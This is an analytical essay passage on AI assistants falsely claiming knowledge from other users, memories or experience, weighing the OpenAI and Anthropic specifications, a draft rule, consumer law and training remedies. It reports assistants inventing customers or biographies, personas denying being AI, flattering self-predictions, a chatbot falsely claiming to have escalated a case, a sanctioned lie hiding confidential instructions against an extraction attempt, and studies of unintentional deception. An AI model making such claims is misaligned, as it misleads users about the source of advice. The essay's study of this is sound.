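Her argument applies equally to denials. The phrase "I don't have access" occurs about 100 times per billion tokens in the general text she used to approximate OLMo 2's early training, and about 1,489 times per billion in the data later used to teach the model which answers people preferred. A model trained on that data might produce the phrase because it was common in training, whether or not the model has access, so neither "I remember" nor "I don't have access" is good evidence by itself of what the model can access.

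Access is much easier to check than consciousness. Suppose the nurse's November note is in the context and the assistant writes, "In November you told me you were thinking of resigning." A developer can run the same request many times with and without the note. If the assistant produces the sentence equally often either way, the note didn't cause it, and the causation condition fails even though the sentence is true.

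Even when an assistant says "As I said earlier", it relies on a record of the conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or the system's instructions, then asked 25 open models who had written it. Seven attributed the assistant's message to themselves. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was the assistant's message and at most 0.07 when it was in either of the other positions. The researchers had supplied the text, so these models were responding to its label. If software labels somebody else's words as the assistant's, the assistant may claim to have said them.

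### Knowing every fact except which conversation this is

The idea of self-location comes from philosophy. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn sack, then realising that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." Perry argued that no description could replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not have made him stop unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

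He used the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is, and what time it is. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this to having a complete map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

Lewis (1979) gives an extreme example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, though he has no further facts about the world to learn.

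A language model can be in much the same position. Suppose a nurse in Leeds and a nurse in Manila send identical first messages to the same assistant, with memory off and the same instructions. Because the contexts are identical, the model computes the same probability for every next token in both chats. Now suppose the software adds the same complete log of the day's conversations to each context, including both nurses' names and cities. The assistant could answer detailed questions about either nurse, but it couldn't tell which of them it was answering. If it told both "You're the first nurse to tell me this today", it would be wrong at least once.

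*Against Self-Location* (2024) calls this kind of ignorance pure self-locating uncertainty, because it concerns the subject's place within a single possible world. The paper's example is a man who doesn't know whether he is Dr Evil or Dr Evil's duplicate.

The software could solve the problem by putting each nurse's name in her own chat, but then the assistant depends on the software to get it right. If the software put the Leeds nurse's November note in the Manila nurse's chat, the assistant might write "In November you told me you were thinking of resigning" to someone who had never mentioned resigning. The assistant might have nothing in its context that reveals the mistake.

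To say "I talk with many people" accurately, a model also needs to know which model it is and how it is being used. *Taken out of context* (2023), a paper about what models know of their own situation, gives the example of a man who reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt without knowing that he himself is Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know that Claude has millions of users without knowing that it is Claude. Even a model that knows it is Claude may be running in a developer's test, where no member of the public is talking to it.

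Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that "there is no such thing as essential indexicality", as quoted in María de Ponte's 2022 article on Perry's later work. Perry defends his account in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). The example of the two nurses doesn't depend on who is right, because the model would compute the same probabilities in both chats whatever philosophers call the missing information.

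### A doctor, a clerk, an agent and a retrained model

Suppose a doctor who has seen ten thousand patients loses all memory of them. After reading her employment file, she can truthfully say "I've treated thousands of people," but she can't say "I've noticed that most of them recover" without seeing their records. Her experience may still inform her judgment, since people with amnesia often keep skills they learned earlier, so her feeling that a rash looks harmless could be worth listening to.

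An ordinary assistant is in a worse position than this doctor, because its chats don't change its weights. It is more like a doctor who has been unable to learn anything since medical school and treats her ten-thousandth patient exactly as she would have treated her first. The number of patients she has seen is no reason to trust her more.

A clerk in a careers office has the opposite problem. He has never met a client, but he has read his colleagues' notes on 300 people who resigned, 180 of whom regretted it. He can report those figures and say where they came from. He can also say "we've noticed that many clients regret it", because "we" can mean the office. "Clients tell me they regret it" would be false, because he didn't take part in the conversations. An assistant whose instructions include a hospital's survey of staff who left is in the same position, so it can say "the hospital's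 survey found".

With agents, it can be hard to say who took part. Suppose another Claude session reads the reports from the 949 sessions in Anthropic's enzyme search. It can say "I found nothing unusual in most of the searches" if "I" refers to the weights or the character, but not if "I" refers to the conversation, because this session did no searching. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal responsibility for agents, raises a case that could be much harder, in which each copy shares different parts of the original's psychology.

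The session can report accurately without solving that problem. If the reports support it, "Most of the other sessions reported nothing unusual" is true on either view, and it makes clear that the session read the reports rather than repeating the searches. "All of us agree" would be a poor substitute, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

In the last case, a developer trains its model further on last month's chats and releases the new version today. If "I" refers to the product, the new version took part in all of those chats, but if it refers to the weights, it took part in none, because a different set of weights produced the replies. Either way, training leaves it with only faint, unlabelled traces of the chats.

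Suppose many of those users regretted resigning, and the model's estimate of how many people regret it has risen from 20% to 25%. The developer could test whether the chats about resigning caused the change by training another copy in the same way but without them. If that copy's estimate stayed at 20%, the chats would be the likely cause. The new model has no way to detect this itself, because it can't compare itself with the other copy.

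The assistant could still say "Some people regret resigning", with slightly better grounds than before. It could say that it had noticed this among its users only if the developer's result were in its context, and then it could simply tell the nurse what the developer had found.

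## What published specifications say, and a rule that would cover the gap

A developer that doesn't want its assistant to write "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left" can say so in its specification, the published document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's specification is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution. Both companies train their models on the principles in these documents and admit that the models don't always follow them.

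OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honesty in terms broad enough to cover the nurse's sentence. But neither OpenAI's October 2025 text nor Anthropic's January 2026 text has a rule about what an assistant may claim to know from its other users.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the "Do not lie" section of the version published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to mislead anyone, whether by "making intentionally untrue statements" or by deliberately withholding something that would change the user's understanding. The assistant should also be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a reasonable user might find the facts surprising or consequential.

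The duty to be forthright fits the nurse's case well, since she would probably be surprised to learn that the assistant knows of no other nurses. The ban on untrue statements fits less well because of the word "intentionally". A model that produces the sentence because it sounds right, without checking whether it has heard from anyone, arguably hasn't lied by that definition. OpenAI's separate section on accuracy partly closes this gap by asking for correct factual claims and telling the assistant to omit any inessential detail it is uncertain about. "Who tell me this" is such a detail, provided the model recognizes the words as a factual claim.

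OpenAI doesn't allow an assistant to make unfounded claims to comfort a user. In one example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI marks "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation.

Several other passages come close to addressing claims of personal observation. OpenAI describes the assistant as having "vast knowledge without first-hand human experience", and warns it against pretending to know what a user in distress is going through. When a sad user asks how the assistant is doing, OpenAI rejects a reply about cosmic rays flipping its bits and getting it down, because that would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects the stiff reply that a large language model has no feelings, and elsewhere discourages reminders that the assistant is an AI. The approved answer is "I'm chugging along as always", followed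 by a question about the user. This guidance is sensible, but most of it concerns feelings, and an assistant can claim to have heard from forty nurses without pretending to feel anything.

The approved examples show how easily people can miss such a claim when they are thinking about something else. In one, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, and the assistant replies that "many people have their own 'unfair grounding' story". That is a generalisation from training, and it is unobjectionable. In another, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from ChatGPT's free plan, and the approved reply includes "Many users in similar situations get a lot of value" from staying on it. These "users" are ChatGPT's own, and the example includes no usage figures. The reply does show that the assistant shouldn't push paid plans, which was OpenAI's purpose,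 but a customer would reasonably take the remark as inside knowledge. "The free plan covers coding hints and email polishing, so you could stay on it until you hit a limit" would serve the same purpose without a claim about other users.

In two further examples, a user asks who is on "the roster of the giants", which could mean any of three teams. If the assistant's memory includes a note that the user follows the San Francisco Giants, OpenAI approves an answer that goes straight to that team's roster. Without the note, OpenAI marks nearly the same answer as a violation. The verdict depends on what was in the context rather than on the wording, and a rule about claimed sources could work the same way.

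In the other example, a user fed up with missing promotions wants a resignation letter for the next day, and the approved reply begins by recalling that the user has "indicated that a top priority for you is saving for a new home". Mentioning this is considerate if the assistant has a record of it. Unlike in the Giants example, though, OpenAI doesn't mention any memory, so the printed exchange shows an assistant recalling something with no apparent source.

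OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. Either change might apply to this behaviour, since a user who asks "What do your other users say?" assumes the assistant can find out. The release notes don't give the new wording.

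A larger revision followed on 29 October. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. That guidance covers using a memory rather than claiming to have one. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut most of its detailed style guidance, so the examples about cosmic rays and the grounded teenager, which came from the style chapter, may be gone. The approach to honesty has probably changed less, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". As of early December 2026, the gap in the 2025 text is clear, but the section added in August may have narrowed it.

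### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's general principle is a better fit. In the January version of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude not to create false impressions of itself, including through "misleading implicature". This covers "This comes up a lot" as well as "Most people who tell me this". But Anthropic doesn't single out claims about other users, so Claude still has to recognise that a friendly aside implies something about itself.

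Anthropic applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, in which Claude states something as true in its own voice, but not to performative assertions, which both Claude and the user know are not Claude's own view. If the nurse asks for the most persuasive case for staying on the ward, Claude can write it even if it doesn't believe the argument.

Claude can also answer within a framework that is clear from context. If a user asks what the Tower means in tarot, Claude can reply "sudden upheaval" without discussing whether cards predict anything. But "The Tower often comes up for people who ask me about resigning" would be misleading even in a conversation about tarot, because the framework only covers what the cards mean, and this sentence implies that Claude remembers other users.

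### A thousand imaginary users

Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the reply that would serve them best as a group. This advice is useful, but it is also the passage a model could most easily turn into a false claim about its users.

Suppose the message is "I'm going to resign before I find another job", and Claude guesses that 300 of the thousand senders have too little saved to get through the next few months. A sentence about savings might be worth 5 points to each of them, and cost each of the other 700 a tenth of a point in reading time. Including it would gain

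300 × 5 − 700 × 0.1 = 1,430 points

so it belongs in the reply. The sum doesn't depend on a good guess. If only 20 of the thousand were short of money, the sentence would still just about earn its place, with a gain of 2 points.

Claude has used the thousand imagined senders to decide what to write, which is their only valid use. They don't support a claim such as "About a third of the people who ask me this have no savings." A random sample of 1,000 real senders would usually put the true share within about three percentage points, but the imagined senders are only as accurate as the guess that produced them. The best model in Bang and colleagues' study was about as informative as 23 real respondents, and imagining ten thousand people instead of one thousand would not raise that figure.

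Claude can honestly draw conditional advice from the exercise, such as "If you don't have a few months' savings, sort that out before you hand in your notice," and the nurse will know whether it applies to her.

### Four ways to specify the behaviour

Both companies already use a general ban on deception, which has the advantage of covering wordings nobody thought of in advance. But the ban is hard to apply, because the model must recognize that a sympathetic remark is a claim about evidence, and anyone checking the reply must decide whether it was deceptive.

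A developer could instead ban particular phrases. In *Claude's Constitution*, as it stood in November 2026, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. They generally prefer judgement, partly because rules fail in unforeseen situations. They also worry that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this didn't help the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the user. By the same reasoning, a model trained never to write "you told me" might learn to be evasive about its memory in general. Testing this prediction would require training a model.

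The more immediate problem is that a list of phrases gets ordinary sentences wrong. The table compares a ban on "people tell me", "I've seen" and "you told me" with a matching rule, under which the assistant may claim only sources it has.

| Sentence | What is in the context | Phrase ban | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people tell me they're glad they left." | Nothing about other users | Catches it | Catches it |
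| "The nurses I talk to are mostly glad they left." | Nothing about other users | Misses it | Catches it |
| "In November you told me you were thinking of resigning." | Her note from November | Blocks a true statement | Allows it |
| "I've seen the rota you uploaded, and Sunday is missing." | The rota | Blocks a true statement | Allows it |
| "I have no record of our earlier chats." | Her note from November | Misses it | Catches it |

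The drawback of the matching rule is that applying it requires knowing what was in the context as well as the reply.

Askell and Carlsmith accept firm rules where errors are severe, where judgement isn't reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Most invented sources aren't severe errors. The case for a rule here is that judgement seems unreliable, because these claims sound like warmth and even OpenAI's approved examples include one.

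The remaining option is to tell the model what it can access. Software could insert a few lines at the start of each chat, such as "Memory is on, and three notes from this user's past chats follow. You cannot see other users' chats. You have no tool for contacting staff." The last line would have contradicted ChatGPT's claim to Allan Brooks that it had escalated his case.

Such a statement is particularly good at preventing false denials. In the earlier case, the assistant should claim access only when it is more than 75% sure. Given an unlabelled block of text that might be the nurse's old chat, it may be only 60% sure and deny having any record. A label could raise that to 99%. But the statement isn't an instruction, so a model told that it can't see other users' chats could still write "people tell me". The statement can also be wrong if the software that writes it has a bug. It makes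 sense to pair the statement with a matching rule and keep the general ban for everything else.

### A draft rule

A matching rule could read as follows:

> Outside a story or game the user has knowingly entered, do not state or imply that you know something from other conversations, your users or your own experience unless your context contains a record of it, and then describe that record accurately. Without such a record, leave out the claimed source or name the source you do have. When someone sincerely asks what you can see, remember or have done, answer from your context, even if you are playing a character. You may decline to give details, but never deny access you have.

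A "record" here means a log, note, file or report of something that happened. Askell and Carlsmith try to explain the rules they give Claude, and a developer could explain this rule by adding a sentence saying that people decide how far to trust advice partly by its source.

The rule forbids the nurse's original sentence but allows "People who write about leaving jobs like yours often describe relief". It also allows "I talk with many people about their jobs" as an answer to someone who wonders whether she is the only one. The rule also covers notes that contain more than the user said. An assistant with the stored note about Nirvana can accurately say "I have a note that you like Nirvana", but not "You told me you like Nirvana".

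The nurse's sentence is an easy test of the rule, though. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers, so a model doesn't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. For this rule, the difficult cases involve characters, customer data and secrets.

### Personas and companions

A hospital might call its staff assistant Joan and give it the manner of a retired ward sister. The rule permits both, because neither implies a source for what the assistant says. It doesn't permit the assistant to say, "In thirty years I never met a nurse who regretted leaving." Writing Joan's thirty years into the instructions wouldn't supply a source, because an invented biography doesn't record real events.

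OpenAI gives each section of the Spec a level of authority. In the 2025 version, "Do not lie" is a default, so a business can override it with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want customers to know. When a customer asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The bot's instructions included the answer, so under the draft rule it would have to say something like "I can't discuss which model I run on."

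If OpenAI adopted the draft rule at the same level as "Do not lie", a mattress shop could override it with the instruction "Tell customers you've slept on every model." To prevent this, the rule would need to be at one of the two levels that businesses can't override. OpenAI says it keeps its highest level for rules it considers necessary across the whole range of developers and users, and prefers to leave businesses wide latitude. That is understandable, but it is hard to think of an honest business that needs its assistant to invent customers. Anthropic could put such a rule in the guidelines on particular issues that Claude's constitution provides for.

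Companion characters are a harder case because users want the invented life. Someone signs up to chat with Mara, a potter in Lisbon, and Mara writes that she burned her hand on the kiln this morning. Without its opening clause, the draft rule would wrongly forbid this. The user chose the character and knows that software writes her lines, so the assertion is what Anthropic calls performative, and the story does the user no harm.

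One night the same user writes, "Has anyone else ever told you they feel like this?" The assistant can't tell from the words alone whether this is a line in the story or a real question from a lonely person. A reasonable policy is to treat the question as sincere whenever the answer could affect something outside the story, such as whether the user sees a doctor or feels abnormal. The assistant can stay in Mara's voice and write, "I can't see anyone else's conversations, but a lot of people have written about feeling this way."

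The rule doesn't have to cover ordinary pleasantries. When a user tells ChatGPT that it is their favourite AI and asks it not to tell the others, OpenAI approves the reply "Your secret's safe with me!" This misleads nobody, even though it is nonsense as a claim about memory and access, because it is a joke in answer to a joke.

### Businesses with real customer data

The rule should not stop a business from using what it knows. The nurse's assistant can report figures from the hospital's exit survey if they are in its context. It should not say "Nurses tell me they're glad", because that presents survey answers as conversations it has had.

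An assistant needs to take more care when it has few records. Suppose a shoe shop's instructions include forms from twelve customers, nine of whom found that a boot ran true to size. The assistant might write "Most of our customers find it true to size," but even if those twelve were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. "Nine of the twelve customers who sent back a form found it true to size" accurately describes the record and shows the buyer how few forms there are.

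Sometimes the instructions contain only a slogan, such as "Our customers love this boot." An assistant can't audit the shop, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to distrust everything a business writes, but the slogan doesn't include a count of satisfied customers. The assistant can describe the boot's features or, if the buyer asks what other people thought, say that it has no reviews.

### Secrets and false denials

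When the nurse comes back in March and asks whether the assistant remembers what she said about her job, the last sentence of the draft rule requires it to check its context and answer yes. If a long chat has pushed her first messages out of view, the assistant must say it can no longer see them. OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations this way, and that users may not realise which parts the model can see. Both cases are simple, but confidential instructions are difficult because OpenAI deliberately allows the assistant to falsely deny having access to them.

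In the example, OpenAI has told the model never to use the word "delve" and has marked the instruction strictly confidential. A user trying to extract the instruction quotes its opening words and asks for a YES or NO answer on whether the model has seen them anywhere recently. OpenAI approves the answer "NO", though it labels that answer a lie.

OpenAI has a serious reason for this. If the model refused only when the user had guessed correctly, each refusal would confirm a guess. Suppose the secret instruction is 20 words long and the user tries up to 50,000 words for each position. If refusals confirmed each correct word, the user would need at most 20 × 50,000, or one million, guesses, which a program could make. Without confirmation, the user would face 50,000²⁰ possible instructions. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie and a lie to revealing the secret, and it permits the lie only for instructions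 explicitly marked confidential.

The draft rule would forbid the lie and require the model to refuse all such questions, so a refusal wouldn't reveal whether the user's guess was right. OpenAI relies on this earlier in the same example, when the model declines to say whether its instructions include "delve". Under the draft rule, the model would sometimes refuse a harmless question about its instructions, which is annoying and may look suspicious. OpenAI expects these situations to be extremely rare in normal use, so the choice makes little practical difference. Still, the exception that allows the lie makes every honest "no" a little less credible, because a user can't tell it from a false one.

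### What the law covers

American consumer law has a similar rule for businesses. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, prohibits a business from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication, that the person giving it exists, that they used the product, or what their experience was. The testimonial must come from a real customer, much as the draft rule requires a real record.

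Whether the rule covers a chatbot depends on what shoppers believe, because it defines a testimonial as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the experience of someone who has used the product. If the mattress shop's assistant has a woman's name and photograph, shoppers may well take "I've slept on this one for a year" that way, but they probably won't if everyone can see that it is software.

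"My customers tell me they sleep better on it" is more believable from a machine, and the Commission's general power over deceptive practices may fit it better. Under the Commission's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do about a product. This closely resembles the three-question test for a misleading sentence. The Commission doesn't have to show that the business intended to deceive anyone, so arguing that a model can't intend anything would not excuse the shop.

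Whether consumer law covers the nurse's case is much less certain. Nobody was selling her anything when the assistant told her that most people were glad they left, although a lawyer might argue that the advice is the product and that she pays for it. The specifications matter most in conversations like hers, which consumer law was not written to address.

Recent chatbot laws mostly address a different mistake, which is taking an AI for a human or a licensed professional. Two such laws have been in force in California since January 2026. The first requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Mara's operator could comply while Mara told users what her other users say. The second prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. It could apply if Joan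 answered questions about medication as "your ward nurse", but not if she falsely reported what other nurses had told her about resigning.

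## Why models make these claims, and how training could change it

A rule in a specification has no effect until a developer trains a model to follow it, and knowing why the model writes "Most people who tell me this end up glad they left" helps with that training. The plausible causes are imitation of human advisers, training on people's preferences, a trained first-person character, and the model's poor knowledge of its own situation. No published experiment appears to have removed one of these causes and counted how many such claims remained. Tests of related behaviour make some causes more likely than others but don't show how much each contributes.

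### Imitation of people who have experience

People who write advice often mention the experience behind it, as in "I've seen this go wrong at three firms". A model trained to predict such text learns to pair advice with claims of experience, and can reproduce those claims without having the experience.

Models could have learned to make such claims from their training data. Gros and colleagues found that raters judged 20% to 30% of the lines impossible for a machine in some of the sources developers commonly used to train dialogue systems in 2022. Many of those lines were presumably about bodies and feelings rather than other users, and training data has changed since then.

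Imitation explains how a model learned the phrase, but not why an assistant that readily says it is an AI still uses the phrase. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found that model replies have a more human-like tone than ordinary web text, and concluded that this tone comes from the later training that makes a model into an assistant. The comparison is a little unfair, since an answer to a question is usually more conversational than the average web page. It would be better to count invented experiences after each training stage of an open model whose developer has published every stage, such as the OLMo 2 model that Šekrst used.

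### Preference training

In preference training, people or judge models choose between two replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Even a slight preference for claims of experience could have a large effect.

Suppose two replies, A and B, are identical except that A includes "people tell me", and raters choose A 55 times in 100. The usual model of such choices gives each reply a reward *r*, and says that

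P(raters choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose A over B 55% of the time, the implied reward difference, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training raises the model's average reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best solution multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, so a model that included the phrase in 2% of such replies before training would include it in about 13% afterward. If raters chose A 45% of the time, the share would fall to about 0.3%.

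So much depends on whether raters prefer replies that make these claims, and no study seems to have measured this with replies that differ only in the claimed source. Evidence on tone suggests that raters don't reward warmth. Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to score how much more probable each reply was after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Across five preference datasets, the replies people preferred were less human-like and less warm than the ones they rejected. In one pair, they rejected "i am 30 years old" as an answer to "how old are you?". In another, they preferred a plain account of the debate over legalizing marijuana to a reply that reminisced about Colorado before legalization.

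But a reply can claim a source in a dry tone, and readers may treat experience as evidence. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case where someone asked academics for lessons from their lives. One answer was a single sentence of advice, and the other described in the first person how its writer deals with hard times. All seven human raters found the second warmer and better justified, and five preferred it overall. It was also much longer, and the question had asked for experience, so the case only illustrates how a preference for first-person experience might arise.

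The most direct evidence that preference training can make the problem worse comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Its written rules included bans on claiming a human life history, memories or actions in the real world. Training on preferences alone made Sparrow break its rules more often. But that result combines all the rules, so it doesn't show whether Sparrow broke these particular ones more often, and Sparrow is now four years old.

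### A settled first person

Developers also train an assistant to have a consistent character with its own manner and opinions. People with firm opinions about careers have usually had one themselves, so a model that learns to sound like them may also claim to have had such experience. This is conjecture, because nobody seems to have compared the same model with and without character training.

The closest evidence comes from models that developers instruct to play a character. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, one of four professional roles and asked questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies without a professional role, but in 36.2% with one. The rate ranged from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon.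 In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

Diep's instructions told the model it was a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, so it was partly following instructions. But it made up the residency itself, which shows how readily a model will fill in a biography. The plain assistant almost always identified itself as an AI, which is some evidence against character training as a major cause. However, a direct question about its knowledge gives a model a strong cue that it is an AI, and it doesn't get that cue while consoling a nurse.

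### Poor knowledge of its own situation

A model may also make these claims because it doesn't know what it can access, especially if the user assumes that it remembers. In the programming conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, one user asked "do you remember our last convo?" and the model replied that it could not. Another opened by saying that their laptop had died in the middle of an earlier conversation about physics, and the model didn't correct the assumption that it remembered. These are single cases, but they suggest that an assistant is more likely to go along with a shared past when the user mentions it in passing. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes a test that generates false memories contradicting what the user said, then asks questions such as "Do you remember when I told you about…" to see whether the assistant goes along with them.

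Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined the broader question of whether models know much about themselves. They tested whether models could predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, which covered demographic bias, exam performance, giving in to pushback, cheating on tasks, misuse, lying under pressure, and agent behaviour. In the pushback evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct exam answers in each subject when the user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the frontier models both with and without extra reasoning.

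They scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean they didn't track it.

| What the predictor had | Who predicted, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
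| The model's measured record in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The same record | Another model, about this one | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody; the researchers took the average | +0.53 |

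A model did barely better than chance at predicting its own behaviour from a description alone. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it did just as well when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. (The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error.) Its predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' predictions are based on a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, rather than on self-knowledge.

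The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback, whatever the subject. The frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', though the data don't rule out a modest advantage.

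The researchers then tried to train four models to know themselves better. They showed each model sample questions and taught it how often it had answered "yes" to similar ones. On new categories of question, the correlation between how often Gemma 4 31B predicted it would say yes and how often it did rose from +0.76 to about +0.95. But the gains mostly stayed within the kind of question used in training. Training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. Another kind of training taught models to predict features of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its reports about how it generally behaves hardly improved.

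None of the nine evaluations was about memory, but the results suggest how far to trust a model's answers to different questions about it. "Do you ever make up experiences?" is about a pattern across many conversations, none of which the model can see. A developer should expect a generic and flattering answer, and should count such claims in real replies instead. "Do you remember what I told you in November?" is easier because the answer depends on whether a note is in the context, but a model might still answer from its general picture of AI assistants without checking. If that picture comes from articles written before per-user memory, the model may deny having a note that is in its context. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its own record could make accurate statements about itself without being able to introspect, which fits their finding that the useful information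 was in the record.

### A training pair that reverses

The most direct correction is to train on pairs of replies that differ only in the source they claim, using the matching rule to decide which reply is better. Suppose a customer writes to a boot shop's assistant, "My new leather boots arrive on Friday. Can I wear them for a 20-kilometre walk on Saturday?" The developer uses this message and the same two replies twice, changing only the rest of the context.

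| In the context | Rejected reply | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other customers | "Wear them at home for a few days first, because customers tell us they can rub on a long walk." | "Wear them at home for a few days first, because they can rub on a long walk." |
| Feedback forms from 85 buyers of this boot, 61 of whom said it rubbed on their first long walk | "Wear them at home for a few days first, because they can rub on a long walk." | "Wear them at home for a few days first, because customers tell us they can rub on a long walk." |

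If the assistant has the forms, its mention of customers is true and helps the buyer by showing that the warning comes from people who bought the same boot. Without the forms, the assistant has made those customers up. A reply that gave the figures would be even better, but it would differ from the other reply in more than the claimed source.

A common method called direct preference optimisation trains on such pairs by minimising

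loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here A is the preferred reply and B the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Both replies begin "Wear them at home for a few days first, because", so the terms for those words are identical and cancel out. Training therefore acts only from the point where one reply continues with "customers" and the other with "they". If the replies had also differed in length, warmth and advice, the model could have learned any of those differences instead.

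Including both contexts is just as important, because a model can then get both pairs right only if its answers depend on the context. A model that never mentions customers would get the second pair wrong, and one that always mentions them would get the first wrong.

Nobody seems to have published results for pairs like these, but Cheng and colleagues showed that a small number of ordinary pairs can change a model's tone. They trained Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like reply. The new model's replies were less human-like, and its overall score on a standard benchmark did not get worse. In a comparison on 500 prompts, raters preferred the new model for 40% and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pairs differed in many ways besides tone, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn something as specific as when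 to mention customers.

### Documents and dialogues written from a specification

A developer can also use a specification to generate training text, such as articles and manuals that describe how the assistant behaves, or sample dialogues in which it behaves that way. If models get their picture of themselves from text about AI assistants, as Blandfort and Pawar suspect, training on more accurate text should make that picture more accurate.

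No published study appears to have tested this on claims about other users. The findings on self-knowledge also suggest that a model might learn to describe the policy correctly without following it. The documents should describe memory conditionally, as in "The assistant can use past chats when the software puts them in its context", so that the description is true whether memory is on or off.

The nearest precedent for training from written rules is Sparrow. Raters judged whether its replies broke each rule, and the researchers trained a reward model on those judgements. Violations fell when they added this reward to the preference training, along with conversations in which people tried to make Sparrow break a rule. That suggests a developer should score a rule about sources separately rather than rely on general preferences to enforce it.

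Mistakes in generated dialogues can make a model less honest in other ways. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed a little wrong medical advice into ordinary training data and measured whether models under pressure then contradicted what they otherwise said was true. With just 1% bad advice, honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5 7B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the original models. These are small models, and bad medical advice is worse than an invented customer, so invented customers may have a much weaker effect. Still, a model that writes training dialogues will probably include an occasional "people often tell me", and somebody needs to remove these before training.

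### Rewards for admitting it afterwards

Another approach lets the model write its reply and then rewards it for reporting honestly on what it wrote. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. After replying, the model receives an instruction to report what the reply should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores only the report's honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original reply, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule.

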